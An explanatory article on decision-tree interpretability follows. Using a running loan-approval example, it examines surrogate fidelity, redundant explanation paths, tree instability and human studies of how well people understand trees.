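# Can decision-tree explanations be trusted? Evaluating interpretability by human surveys

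## Decision trees, their explanations, and what it means to trust one

A decision tree is a model that classifies a case through a sequence of questions, where each answer determines the next question. Learning programs build trees from records of past cases and use them to classify new ones, such as a loan application as "accept" or "reject", or a mushroom as "edible" or "poisonous". Trees have a reputation as the most readable models in machine learning, because the questions and answers that led to a result also explain it. A neural network offers no comparable explanation, because its output comes from arithmetic on a very large number of learned weights, almost none of which mean anything to a reader.

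Explanations matter most where someone has to answer for a decision. Banks, for example, must by law be able to explain why they refused a customer credit, as Burkart and Huber (2020) note in *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning*. It is harder to say whether people should trust a decision tree's explanation. No accepted formula measures how well a person understands an explanation, so researchers give people tasks and rating scales, ask them whether an explanation seems reasonable, and record whose advice they follow. These methods measure different things, so an explanation can do well on one and badly on another.

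### A lender's tree

Suppose a lender uses a small decision tree to decide on loan applications. The lender first checks whether the applicant's income is above a threshold. If it is not, the lender checks for missed payments, accepting the applicant if there are none and rejecting the applicant otherwise. If the income is above the threshold, the lender checks whether the applicant owns a home. The lender accepts homeowners without further checks and checks the others for missed payments, again accepting only those with none.

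The end points of a tree are its leaves, and each leaf holds a prediction. This tree has five.

| Leaf | Income above threshold? | Owns a home? | Missed payments? | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | – | none | accept |
| B | no | – | one or more | reject |
| C | yes | yes | – | accept |
| D | yes | no | none | accept |
| E | yes | no | one or more | reject |

The depth of a tree is the largest number of questions that any case has to pass, here three. The questions and answers that lead from the top to a leaf form a path, and the path is what people usually see as the explanation. Take an applicant with a high income who rents her home and has missed one payment. She ends at leaf E, and the lender could read her the path: "Your income is above our threshold, you do not own a home, and you have missed a payment, so we have rejected your application." (Her income made no difference,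 as it happens, since an applicant with a low income and a missed payment fails too. Anyone with the whole tree in hand can find such redundant conditions.)

A path explains one decision, while the whole tree explains all of them. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, draw the same distinction for if-then rules, where the set of rules is the model and the single rule that applies to a case is a local explanation. The difference hardly matters in a tree with five leaves, but a tree of depth ten can have 1,024 leaves even though no applicant answers more than ten questions. A model is simulatable if a person can work out what it will output for a given case. Because whole trees and single paths can differ so much in size, Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, suggests two versions of simulatability,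 one based on the size of the whole model and the other on the work a single prediction takes. Lipton concludes that no model is interpretable merely because it is a decision tree, and that a deep tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

### Which model the tree describes

In the simplest case, the tree is the model the lender runs, and its output is the decision. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues for using such models and holds that they provide their own explanations, which are faithful to what they compute. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, are more cautious. They treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that still has to be checked, and they cite attention mechanisms, the parts of a language model that weight some words above others, which researchers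 first took for built-in explanations and later came to doubt. A tree's path is a more reliable explanation than attention because the comparisons along the path are the computation, provided nobody has reworded or dropped any of the questions to tidy the display.

Often, though, the tree is a surrogate that imitates another model to explain its decisions. Craven and Shavlik described an early method, TREPAN, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. TREPAN has a trained neural network label the training cases. At each point where the tree might branch, the program generates artificial cases that fit the answers to the tree's earlier questions, has the network label those too, and picks the next question that best separates the network's labels. It stops when a branch almost certainly contains a single class or when the tree reaches a size limit. The tree therefore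 learns to predict the network's output, whether or not that output is correct.

When such a system is in use, the black box classifies and the surrogate supplies the explanations, as *Concept Tree* (2019) states explicitly. An applicant rejected by a network would read reasons from a tree that had no part in the decision. The usual safeguard is fidelity, the share of cases in which the surrogate gives the same output as the model it imitates. TREPAN's trees reached between 85.7 and 95.9 percent fidelity on four data sets.

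Rudin thinks this is not good enough, for two reasons, the second stronger than the first. The first is that an explanation with perfect fidelity would make the original model superfluous, so explanations of black boxes "must be wrong" somewhere. If a surrogate agrees with the original 90 percent of the time, she argues, a tenth of its explanations are incorrect, and a user who cannot tell which tenth cannot trust any of them. A lender can partly address this by withholding the explanation whenever the two models disagree, since its software has both outputs for every applicant. That remedy does not work for her second objection, that a surrogate can match the original's outputs while using completely different features. Her example is a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data she discusses, so an accurate surrogate could give a person's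 race as the reason, although the original model did not use race. In lending, a network might use length of employment while its surrogate splits on home ownership, because people in long employment tend to own homes. A rejected applicant who then bought a home to improve their chances would be acting on a false explanation.

There is one exception to "must be wrong". Random forests and boosted ensembles combine the outputs of many trees. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, a 2026 survey, reports Vidal and Schiffer's result that any such model can be compiled into a single tree with the same output for every possible input. Rudin's reasoning still largely holds, because a lender with such a tree could use it instead of the forest. But even the smallest equivalent tree may be too large for anyone to read.

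*ReShap* (2026) fitted a decision tree as a surrogate for a neural network that had learned to play the video game Ms. Pac-Man. The researchers showed 50 participants the tree and some game states, asked which move the tree would choose, and recorded correct answers, response times and, after four trials, a trust rating from 1 to 5. They chose the tree partly because it outperformed the network at the game, which means the two do not always make the same moves. A participant who predicts the tree perfectly has therefore learned how the tree plays, but may know less about how the network plays.

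A tree can also replace part of a neural network. *NBDT* (Wan, Dunlap and colleagues, 2020) kept an image-recognition network but replaced its last layer with a tree. The network turns a picture into a list of numbers, and the tree uses those numbers to choose among the classes, so the tree takes part in the decision. The researchers added the labels on its branches afterwards from WordNet, a database that arranges nouns by meaning. The branch above "dog" and "cat", for example, received the label "mammal". We cannot tell from the label whether the numbers at that branch pick out mammals or furry things photographed indoors.

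### Four questions in one

Someone who asks whether a decision-tree explanation can be trusted may have any of these in mind:

- Can people follow it?
- Does it seem reasonable to them?
- Is it faithful, so that it truly describes how the model reached its output?
- Does it help people rely on the model when the model is right, and only then?

Fürnkranz and colleagues give a testable definition of how well people can follow a model. One model is more *comprehensible* than another for a given task if a person makes fewer mistakes when applying it to new, randomly chosen cases. Many researchers also record how long people take. To compare the lender's tree with a rival, a researcher would give people the details of some new applicants, ask them to work out each model's result, and count the errors. A perfect score would show that people can operate the tree. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and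 colleagues (2026) argue in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* that being able to predict a model's output is essential to interpretability but not enough, because a person's mental model can give the right outputs but reach them in a different way, as a surrogate tree can.

Fürnkranz and colleagues distinguish two ways a model can seem reasonable. A model is more *justifiable* than another if it violates fewer constraints from the user's prior knowledge. For example, most people would say that a missed payment should never help an applicant. If the predictions at leaves A and B were swapped, the lender's tree would be just as easy to apply, but it would accept poor applicants because they had missed payments. A model is more *plausible* than another if a user is more likely to accept it, meaning to agree that it is satisfactory or right. There is no outside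 standard for plausibility, so researchers have to ask users. Fürnkranz and colleagues illustrate the difference with machine-made rules about which cities offer a high quality of life. Users liked a rule that picked cities where many events take place. They gave low ratings to a rule that counted the musical records made in a city and the companies in it, although nothing in that rule contradicts what people know.

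On their account, each property presupposes the one before, since nobody can check a model against prior knowledge without comprehending it, and a model that conflicts with prior knowledge will not be plausible. This ordering makes sense conceptually but looks doubtful as a prediction about people, who can accept an explanation without being able to apply it, or apply one without accepting it. Bibal and Frénay (2016), in *Introduction to Interpretability in Machine Learning*, relay the observation that doctors may refuse a simple, easily read tree because they do not believe that anything so simple could represent a complex medical situation.

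Jacovi and Goldberg define *faithfulness* as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending with a persuasive explanation that does not describe what the model did, and they call this possibly the worst case. They also argue that a test of faithfulness should not include people's judgements of an explanation's quality, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation.

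More surprisingly, they exclude people's success at a task. In their thought experiment, an explanation system highlights random meaningful words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users soon learn to distrust the model's predictions when punctuation is highlighted, so their decisions improve even though every explanation is false. They admit the example is contrived, but any correlation between how good explanations look and how often the model is right would produce a milder form of the same effect.

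Researchers disagree about what counts as the same reasoning process. Jacovi and Goldberg find that much of the work on faithfulness assumes that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way, an assumption Jacovi and Goldberg state but do not defend. If it holds, high fidelity is good evidence of faithfulness. Rudin's rearrest example directly contradicts it, and her view seems better for surrogate trees because correlated features are common in records about people. Jacovi and Goldberg would replace the yes-or-no verdict with an assessment of how faithful an explanation is for particular models and kinds of input.

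*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of studies in which people make decisions with the help of AI, separates trust from reliance. Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure with questionnaires, while reliance is what people do with the advice. People overrely when they accept wrong advice and underrely when they reject correct advice. To rely appropriately, they must distinguish correct advice from wrong advice and act accordingly. Trust ratings do not show whether they do this, because someone may trust a system highly without ever assessing its advice.

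Even the behavioural measure needs careful interpretation. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI's advice was correct in 75 percent of trials. Participants in one condition followed 67.8 percent of the correct advice and overrode 43.8 percent of the wrong advice; in another, the figures were 77.4 and 35.4 percent. Across all trials, the rate of correct decisions to follow or override was about 62 percent in the first condition and about 67 percent in the second. The second group did better because it followed more advice, both correct and wrong, and most of the advice was correct. It was not better at spotting errors. A participant who accepted every recommendation without reading it would have been right in 75 percent of trials, more often than either group.

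It also matters what people are trusting the model to do. Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, describe trust as the belief that the model will keep to a particular contract, and insist on naming the contract. They consider a model that does no better than chance on a two-way choice. If an explanation reveals that it does well on some groups of loan applicants and badly on others, a loan officer can sensibly trust it for the groups it does well on. An explanation may support trust on only a narrow point. Anyone who sees the lender's whole tree can confirm that it contains no question about race or postcode, and so has good reason to trust it on that point, but the tree doesn't show how many of the accepted applicants will repay.

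### Why researchers turned to human studies

When Craven and Shavlik evaluated TREPAN, they could compute accuracy and fidelity, but they found the comprehensibility of a tree "problematic to measure". They used its size instead, counting its branching points and the symbols in its questions. Bibal and Frénay call such substitute measures heuristics. Heuristics are exact and easy to compute, but they cannot compare models of different types, because a node in a tree is not equivalent to a node in a neural network. Fürnkranz and colleagues also quote a complaint by Pazzani, from 2000, that no study had shown that people find smaller models more comprehensible. Surveys can compare different types of model, since a person can look at a tree and a list of rules and say which is clearer, but Bibal and Frénay add that the answers are hard to quantify.

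Interpretability is hard to measure without an agreed definition, and Lipton found in 2016 that it had none. Researchers were calling their models interpretable without saying in what sense. Doshi-Velez and Kim wrote in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) that existing evaluations relied on some notion of "you'll know it when you see it". *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing* (2025) still reports that there is no universally agreed definition, and Barbiero and colleagues (2026) object that existing definitions do not specify how to test a model for interpretability.

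Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed three levels of evaluation without waiting for a definition of interpretability. The levels differ in how close they come to actual use.

*Application-grounded* evaluation puts real users on the real task. For example, loan officers would process applications with and without the tree's paths, and researchers would check whether the paths help them catch more of the model's mistakes. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding baseline, which is how much another person's explanation would have helped. This level gives the strongest evidence and costs the most, because experts' time is expensive.

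*Human-grounded* evaluation still tests people but simplifies the task so that untrained volunteers can take part. Volunteers might choose the better of two explanations, or predict the model's output from an explanation and a case, whether or not that output is correct, which is called forward simulation. They might also name a change that would reverse the output, such as buying a home for the applicant at leaf E. Most research on decision trees is of this kind, and its results apply to loan officers only if the simplified task keeps what matters in the real one.

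*Functionally grounded* evaluation involves no people. The researcher picks a formal property, such as the number of leaves, and improves it. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the kind of model or the property in question, and they mention decision trees as a kind that many already regard as interpretable. It is unclear how far that reputation rests on experiments, since experiments are scarce. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 of them used terms that suggested an evaluation with people, and 128, or 0.7 percent, had carried one out. The search covered only titles and abstracts, so it will have missed studies that mention their participants elsewhere, but Suh and colleagues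 point out that even ten times as many would be just 7 percent. They also found weaknesses in the 128. Thirteen did not report how many people took part, and many asked participants little more than a yes-or-no question about whether the method was explainable.

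## What can be calculated from a tree without asking anyone

Researchers can measure many properties of a tree without running an experiment with people. For example, a program can count the tree's leaves, or the conditions on its paths, in a fraction of a second. But none of these counts is an accepted measure of understanding, and trees that explain nothing get the best scores on some of them.

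### Counting leaves and questions

Each question and each leaf of a tree is a node, so the lender's tree, with four questions and five leaves, has nine nodes. Three of its paths have two conditions and the other two have three, so the average path length is 12/5, or 2.4.

This average gives every leaf the same weight, even though far more applicants may end at one leaf than at another. Suppose that out of 100 applicants, 39 end at leaf A, 1 at B, 40 at C, 16 at D and 4 at E. The average applicant is then checked against 2.2 conditions. *Why Do Tree Ensemble Approximators Not Outperform the Recursive-Rule eXtraction Algorithm?* (2024) proposes this weighted average, called CREP, as a measure of interpretability, because a long rule does little harm if it rarely applies. Since a rare outcome barely affects the average, the paper adds a version that treats each outcome separately. In the lender's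 case, the 95 accepted applicants are checked against about 2.2 conditions on average, while the five rejected ones, who are the most likely to want an explanation, are checked against 2.8.

These figures depend on how the lender arranges the questions. The lender could ask about missed payments first, accept everyone who has none, and require everyone else to have both an income above the threshold and a home. This tree makes the same decision as the original for every possible applicant and still has a depth of three, but it has four leaves instead of five, seven nodes instead of nine, and an average path length of 2.25. Anyone who fully understood either tree would know the same things about who gets a loan, so these counts reflect how the tree is drawn at least as much as the lending policy.

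### Correct paths with unnecessary conditions

An applicant with a high income, no home and no missed payments ends at leaf D. The lender could tell her, "Your income is above our threshold, you do not own a home, and you have no missed payments, so we have accepted your application." This explanation is true and lists the checks in the order the lender made them, but the first two conditions are unnecessary because any applicant with no missed payments is accepted. She gets a loan at leaf A if her income is low, at leaf C if it is high and she owns a home, and at leaf D if it is high and she does not. A friend with a low income and no missed payments who heard the full explanation might wrongly decide not to apply.

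Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2020), in *On Explaining Decision Trees*, give an exact definition of the shorter explanation, which we can call a minimal sufficient reason. Take a model f that gives a case the prediction c, and a set S of conditions that the case satisfies. S is a minimal sufficient reason if it passes two tests:

- Every possible case x that satisfies S has f(x) = c.
- For every smaller set that remains after removing conditions from S, some possible case satisfies the smaller set and has f(x) ≠ c.

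The first test makes the reason sufficient, and the second makes it minimal. To find such a reason for leaf D, list the leaves with the opposite prediction and note which of the applicant's conditions keep her out of each. Her income and her clean record both keep her out of leaf B, but only her clean record keeps her out of leaf E. A sufficient reason has to retain at least one condition from each list, and "no missed payments" is on both. The same procedure for all five leaves gives this result:

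| Leaf | Path | Minimal sufficient reason on the path |
|---|---|---|
| A (accept) | low income, no missed payments | no missed payments |
| B (reject) | low income, missed payment | the whole path |
| C (accept) | high income, owns a home | the whole path |
| D (accept) | high income, no home, no missed payments | no missed payments |
| E (reject) | high income, no home, missed payment | no home, missed payment |

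Three of the five paths contain at least one unnecessary condition, and 59 of the 100 applicants would receive one of these paths as their explanation. Giving minimal reasons instead would cut the average explanation from 2.2 conditions to 1.45. The extra condition at leaf E may do the most harm, because a rejected applicant who reads "your income is above our threshold" among the reasons could think her high income counted against her.

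A minimal reason is not always the shortest one available. Suppose a homeowner with a high income and no missed payments ends at leaf C. Neither condition on her path can be removed, so the path is a minimal reason. But having no missed payments would have been enough on its own, and the path does not mention it because the lender never checked. Izza and colleagues therefore distinguish reasons restricted to the path from reasons that can use everything known about the case.

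Trees trained on real data have the same fault. Izza and colleagues trained trees on 80 public data sets with two learning programs. The first is designed specifically to build interpretable trees, and they limited it to a depth of six; the second generally built deeper trees. On average, 32.1 percent of the paths were redundant with the first program and 46.9 percent with the second. On a lending data set, the figures were 73 and 69 percent, and about a quarter of the conditions on those redundant paths were unnecessary. On another credit data set, they were 38 and 46 percent. These are percentages of paths, and a redundant path may apply to many applicants or almost none. The redundant paths covered an average of 20.1 and 37.7 percent of the space of possible cases, but that space includes combinations of answers that no real applicant would have.

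Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva later checked 24 example trees from textbooks and research papers and found at least one redundant path in every tree (*On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, 2022). In one very deep tree, a path of length 40 could be reduced to five or six features. They also checked published trees from programs that search for an optimal small tree, and usually between 55 and 75 percent of the paths were still redundant.

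They also prove that some redundancy is unavoidable. For example, a lender might accept anyone with at least one of ten kinds of guarantee. A tree has to test for the guarantees one at a time, so whatever the order, an applicant who has only the last one follows a path with ten conditions, although the last is enough to accept her. Similarly, two of the four paths in the rearranged version of the first lender's tree contain redundant conditions, yet no smaller tree could make the same decisions, since all three features matter and each needs at least one test.

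Izza and colleagues conclude that decision trees should not count as interpretable if interpretability means short explanations. The conclusion depends on that definition, because they show that paths are longer than logic requires but did not test whether people understand the shorter version better. The full path is also arguably more faithful, because it records what the computer did, while the minimal reason describes what would have been enough. An auditor who wants to know whether the lender looked at income needs the path, but an applicant who wants to know what the decision depended on is better off with the minimal reason. The lender can supply both, since removing the redundancy took an average of 0.06 seconds per tree for the program aimed at interpretable trees, compared with 70 seconds to train one.

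### One policy, many trees

The order of the questions can also mislead, because readers naturally take the top question to be the most important. Some standard measures of a feature's importance change with the order too. The lender's two trees put different questions at the top but make identical decisions. *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (McTavish, Boner and colleagues, 2025) calls such trees predictively equivalent and converts both into a single formula with no order. The lender's formula would be to accept an applicant who has no missed payments, or who has a high income and owns a home. The formula also handles missing data better. If an applicant's income is unknown, the original tree stops at its first question, but the formula still accepts her if she has no missed payments.

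McTavish and colleagues then counted how many equivalent trees turn up in practice. They scored trees by combining errors with a penalty for each leaf, and collected every small tree that scored within a set margin of the best. For COMPAS, a data set about rearrest after prison, there were about 12,800 such trees on average, but only about 2,100 differed in their decisions. On three other data sets, between 8 and 20 percent of the trees differed in their decisions. *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (Marques-Silva, 2025) shows that the simplification method used for the conversion can take exponentially long on some trees, and can wrongly judge whether two trees are equivalent unless it respects certain constraints. The running time is unlikely to matter for a tree small enough to show to an applicant.

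Even without the duplicates, about 2,100 different trees fit the COMPAS data almost equally well, so a small change in the data can make the learning program produce a different one. *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models* (Bertsimas and Digalakis, 2023) gives a medical example, using records of 930 patients with sarcoma, a type of cancer. A tree trained on half of the data had depth four and used five features, but after retraining on all of the data, it had depth two and used two features. A doctor who had learned to work with the first tree would have to learn the second from scratch.

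Two trees can make the same predictions for most patients using different rules, so Bertsimas and Digalakis compare the trees' structures as well as their predictions. They pair up the paths of the two trees to make the total difference as small as possible. This total counts differences in the range of values each path allows and in its prediction, plus a penalty for each unpaired path. They express the result as a percentage of an upper bound on how far apart two trees of that depth can be. The two sarcoma trees were 11.21 percent apart. Trees chosen with a method designed for stability were 0.18 percent apart, used the same features, and differed in a single threshold.

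The method trains many trees on an early batch of the data and many more on the full set, then favours trees from the second group that are accurate and close to the first group. Across six medical data sets, the most stable candidates were 38 percent closer to the earlier trees than the most accurate candidates were. Their predictive performance, measured by how well a model ranks patients with the outcome above patients without it, was 4.6 percent lower. The stable trees were also smaller, averaging about 44 nodes instead of 56. Bertsimas and Digalakis claim that a doctor would be more likely to trust a retrained tree that resembles the old one. That seems plausible, but measuring the distance between trees cannot confirm it.

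Lenders face the same problem, because whether a past borrower defaulted is partly luck. If a few borrowers with a 20 percent chance of default had repaid instead of defaulting, the lender would have different records and perhaps a different tree. *Decomposing Observational Multiplicity in Decision Trees* (Cavus, 2026) studies this in credit-risk data by splitting the variance of a predicted probability into two parts. The first is the uncertainty within a leaf, which equals p(1 − p)/n for a leaf with n past borrowers and a default probability of p. The second comes from changes in the tree itself, and in some data sets it was more than 15 times the first.

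Suppose a leaf has 100 past borrowers and a default probability of 0.2. The variance of that estimate within the leaf is 0.2 × 0.8/100 = 0.0016, which is a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. If changes in the tree add 15 times as much variance, the standard deviation rises to 16 points. A lender who says "this estimate rests on 100 similar borrowers" would leave out the larger source of uncertainty, which is that another tree would have grouped the applicant with different people. Cavus suggests withholding predictions for applicants whose results vary a lot between trees.

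A path through an unstable tree is still faithful if the lender uses that tree, because it describes how the lender reached the decision. But instability weakens any conclusion that goes beyond this particular tree, such as that home ownership is a good sign of repayment, or that an applicant who buys a home will succeed next year. By then the lender may have retrained the tree and dropped the question about home ownership.

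### Fidelity and the surrogate that always says yes

For a surrogate tree, researchers usually report both size and fidelity, which is the rate at which the tree agrees with the model it imitates. Suppose a neural network makes the lender's decisions and the lender's tree is a surrogate for it. Each rejects five of the 100 applicants, and they agree on three of those rejections. They therefore disagree about four applicants, two rejected only by the network and two only by the tree, so fidelity is 96 percent.

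A surrogate that accepts everyone agrees with the network on 95 of the 100 applicants, so its fidelity is 95 percent, only one point lower than the tree's, even though it cannot explain any rejections. It also has one leaf and no questions, which makes it smaller than every other tree. A researcher looking for a small surrogate with high fidelity could therefore choose it. The paper that introduced CREP ran into a version of this problem and excluded models with a single rule from its search, calling them "meaningless" because they give every case the same label.

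A better remedy is to calculate fidelity separately for each of the network's outputs. The lender's tree agrees with 93 of the 95 acceptances (98 percent) and three of the five rejections (60 percent), while the surrogate that accepts everyone agrees with all the acceptances and none of the rejections. Averaging the two percentages gives 79 percent for the lender's tree and 50 percent for the surrogate that accepts everyone, a much more informative comparison than 96 against 95. The 60 percent is a rough estimate because it is based on only five rejections, and a lender would want to check many more.

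Measured agreement also depends on which cases are tested. A surrogate can match the network on typical applicants and fail on unusual ones, and a figure calculated only from typical applicants would miss those failures. Even perfect agreement on both outputs would not answer Rudin's objection that the surrogate may use different features from the network.

### Scores meant to stand in for people

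Some researchers have gone further and tried to build scores that predict what people would find interpretable. One of the largest attempts is *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025). In reinforcement learning, a program learns a policy, a rule that chooses an action in each situation, by trial and reward. The researchers took neural networks that had already learned to play video games or control simulated robots, and trained simpler models to imitate them. These included decision trees, linear formulas, small neural networks, and "oblique" trees, whose questions combine several features in a sum. They produced about 40,000 policies in all.

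They then rewrote each policy as a plain Python program with every operation written out in sequence, which they call unfolding. Without this step, a specialised software library might run a large model as fast as a small one, and the timings would reflect the library rather than the model. They measured each program in two ways, matching Lipton's two versions of simulatability. The time to compute one action is a proxy for the effort of following a single decision, and the program's size in bytes is a proxy for the effort of reading the whole model.

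Trees scored as more interpretable than neural networks on computing time, because each decision uses only one path, but neural networks could score better on size than trees with a similar number of parameters. No type of model had the best balance of interpretability and performance on every task. A tree did best on the video game Pong, and a small neural network did best on a spacecraft-landing task.

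To validate their scores, Kohler and colleagues note that their results agree with earlier user studies, in which people found trees easier to understand than models built from equations. Their result for size fits those studies less neatly, but it fits Lipton's argument that a compact network can be easier to grasp than a very deep tree. Since the studies support one result and Lipton's argument supports the other, it is hard to think of a result that would have counted against the scores. Kohler and colleagues also found that neural networks with better scores took less time to verify formally, which means using software to prove that a network never takes a certain action in certain situations. This is useful to know, but verification time measures a computer's work rather than how well people understand the network.

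A more basic reason to doubt computing time as a measure of interpretability is that operations a processor does quickly can be hard for people. One of the unfolded programs, for example, multiplies a measurement by 30.830 and adds the result to other similar products. A processor does this almost as quickly as it compares two numbers, but most people can compare two numbers at a glance and would need a calculator for the multiplication. Computing time may therefore rank models correctly within one type, where the operations are alike, but incorrectly across types, where researchers most need a score.

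CREP has had even less testing. Its developers judged it appropriate partly because it gave poor scores to rule lists that they themselves found hard to read, and they gave two examples. The reasoning behind it is sensible, because anyone who reaches the fifth rule in an ordered list has to know that the first four do not apply, so a list with few rules can take longer to use than a tree with more leaves. CREP counts these extra conditions, which a simple count of rules leaves out. Finding out whether difficulty grows in proportion to the number of conditions would require testing readers.

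To validate such a score, researchers would have to test its predictions on people. They could choose pairs of models that two scores rank differently, such as a short rule list with a high CREP and a larger tree with a low one, and ask people to work out the output for new cases. The better score would more often predict which model led to fewer errors and faster answers. The models and participants should be different from those used to design the score. The score should also predict better than a count of leaves, to justify its added complexity. Researchers would need to test reading a whole model separately from following one path, because the experiments by Kohler and colleagues suggest that a model can be good for one and bad for the other.

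## Experiments that score people as they use a tree

CREP and computing time are indirect measures of how well people can use a tree. Researchers can also measure this directly by showing someone a tree, asking a question that the tree answers, and recording whether the person answers correctly and how long they take. With the lender's tree, a researcher might ask what happens to an applicant with a low income, a home and one missed payment. The correct answer is "reject". A respondent who says "accept" has probably counted the home in the applicant's favour, although the lender never checks whether low earners own one.

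This design directly measures comprehensibility, defined as making few mistakes on new cases, and nobody has to judge whether an answer is good. But the results depend heavily on what the researcher asks, whom they ask and what they compare the score with.

### Trees against tables

An early experiment, *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011), tested decision tables, binary trees and two kinds of if-then rules on business students who had never used any of these formats. The students classified cases, checked whether a model agreed with a statement, and decided whether two models were equivalent. They were significantly more accurate, faster and more confident with tables than with trees or either kind of rule, and afterwards they voted tables the easiest to use. Larger models made their answers slower,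 less accurate and less confident.

A decision table lists combinations of conditions with their outcomes, so that each case fits exactly one row. The earlier table of the lender's five leaves is almost a decision table. It represents the same lending policy as the tree, but a reader can find an applicant's outcome by scanning for the matching row instead of following branches. The reputation of trees as the most readable kind of model therefore depends partly on what people compare them with, usually rules and neural networks. The result may not carry over to models with dozens of features, because a table needs a column for each feature, while a path through a tree includes only the features it uses.

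### Six tasks about animals

Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, studied only trees and varied their structure. They used a data set of 101 animals in seven classes, such as mammals, birds and amphibians, with features such as whether an animal has feathers or lays eggs. They built 11 trees from this data, with 3 to 11 leaves and depths between 2 and 7, and wrote 98 questions about trees. Of the 69 respondents, 52 answered everything and 17 did only the first task. The 52 were 26 informatics students who had taken at least an introductory data-mining course, 19 data-mining experts, and 7 other IT specialists with little or no experience of trees.

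| Task | What the respondent did | Questions | Correct | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | found the class that the tree gives an animal | 30 | 97.6% | 17.8 s |
| Explain | marked which features must change, must stay the same or are irrelevant if the animal is to end up in another class | 18 | 87.7% | 27.3 s |
| Validate | checked whether the tree agrees with a general statement | 23 | 96.0% | 15.9 s |
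| Discover | found an unusual property of some members of a class | 8 | 72.8% | 25.9 s |
| Rate | rated how comprehensible a whole tree is | 11 | – | – |
| Compare | said which of two trees was more comprehensible, and by how much | 8 | – | – |

The applicant at leaf E of the lender's tree has a high income, no home and a missed payment. An "explain" question about her would be "What has to happen for her to end at leaf C?" Her income must stay above the threshold and she must buy a home, and her missed payment becomes irrelevant. Respondents had to click once for each feature on the path, which accounts for some of the extra time this task took.

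For the "discover" task, Piltaver and colleagues built trees that put most members of a class in one leaf and a few exceptions in another. In one tree, most birds shared a leaf and the flightless ones had their own. Respondents had to notice the split and name the unusual property. To do this, they had to compare two leaves of the same class, because no single path contains the answer.

Almost everyone could classify with a tree. The few errors did not become more common as the questions got harder, and Piltaver and colleagues attributed them to slips. Correctness was so close to 100 percent that it cannot separate a good tree from a slightly worse one, but answer time still can. The median time for a question closely followed how difficult respondents found it.

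Two of the harder tasks also showed a larger gap between experts and students. Experts classified 99 percent of the animals correctly, and students, who made about three times as many errors, still got close to 97 percent right. In the "explain" task, experts got 96 percent right and students 83 percent. In "discover", experts got 89 percent and students 64 percent. The two groups did equally well in "validate". A researcher who had only asked people to classify animals would have concluded that students understand trees nearly as well as experts.

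Piltaver and colleagues chose animals as a subject that everyone knew, so that differences in background knowledge would not distort the results. But someone who reads that an animal has feathers and lays eggs can answer "bird" without looking at the tree, so some of the 97.6 percent may reflect knowledge of animals.

Respondents also took longer over statements with a negation, found them harder and got more of them wrong. This effect was larger than that of any property of the tree, so it matters when wording explanations. For example, the lender's path for leaf E includes "you do not own a home". "You rent your home" would probably be easier to understand, if it is true of everyone who reaches that leaf.

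### The distance to an answer and the size of the tree

*Question depth*, the depth of the deepest leaf a person needs to answer a question, mattered most for speed. A question about one low-income applicant has a question depth of 2 in the lender's tree. To confirm that the lender rejects everyone who has missed a payment and does not own a home, a respondent has to check both leaf B and leaf E. Leaf E is three questions down, so the question depth is 3.

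Piltaver and colleagues isolated the effect of question depth by comparing each respondent's results on questions that differed by one step in depth, while the number of leaves and the *branching factor* stayed the same. The branching factor is the number of answers that each question in the tree allows, which is two throughout the lender's tree. In the "classify" task, deeper questions took significantly longer in 13 of 18 comparisons, and respondents found them significantly harder in 16 of 18. In the other three scored tasks, people also made more mistakes on deeper questions, but the increase was not statistically significant.

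More leaves also slowed people down, but only when the question was not trivial. The effect was closer to that of question depth in "validate" and "discover", where people have to look over more of the tree.

Ratings of whole trees followed a different pattern. The average ratings of the 11 trees had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of leaves, 0.88 with the number of nodes, 0.57 with depth and 0.17 with the branching factor. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the ratings rose in a straight line with the property.) People seem to judge a tree by its total size, while the time they need for one case depends on how deep the answer lies. Total size and the depth of the answer match Lipton's two versions of simulatability. A tree can therefore get a poor rating and still serve most applicants well if the common cases end near the top. Piltaver and colleagues recommend building trees this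 way. The rearranged version of the lender's tree, which starts with missed payments, settles every application with a clean record after one question.

They also proposed two measures of their own. For a tree with n leaves, the first is

c₁ = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ

where d is the depth of a leaf and w is a weight that the researcher chooses for it. The second is

c₂ = w₁B₁ + w₂B₂ + … + wₙBₙ

where B is the sum of the branching factors of all the questions on the path to that leaf. If every weight is 1, the lender's original tree has c₁ = 2 + 2 + 2 + 3 + 3 = 12 and c₂ = 24, and the rearranged tree has 9 and 18. In both cases c₂ is twice c₁, and this holds for every binary tree, because each question on a path adds 1 to the depth and 2 to the branching sum. The two measures can disagree only when some questions have more than two answers.

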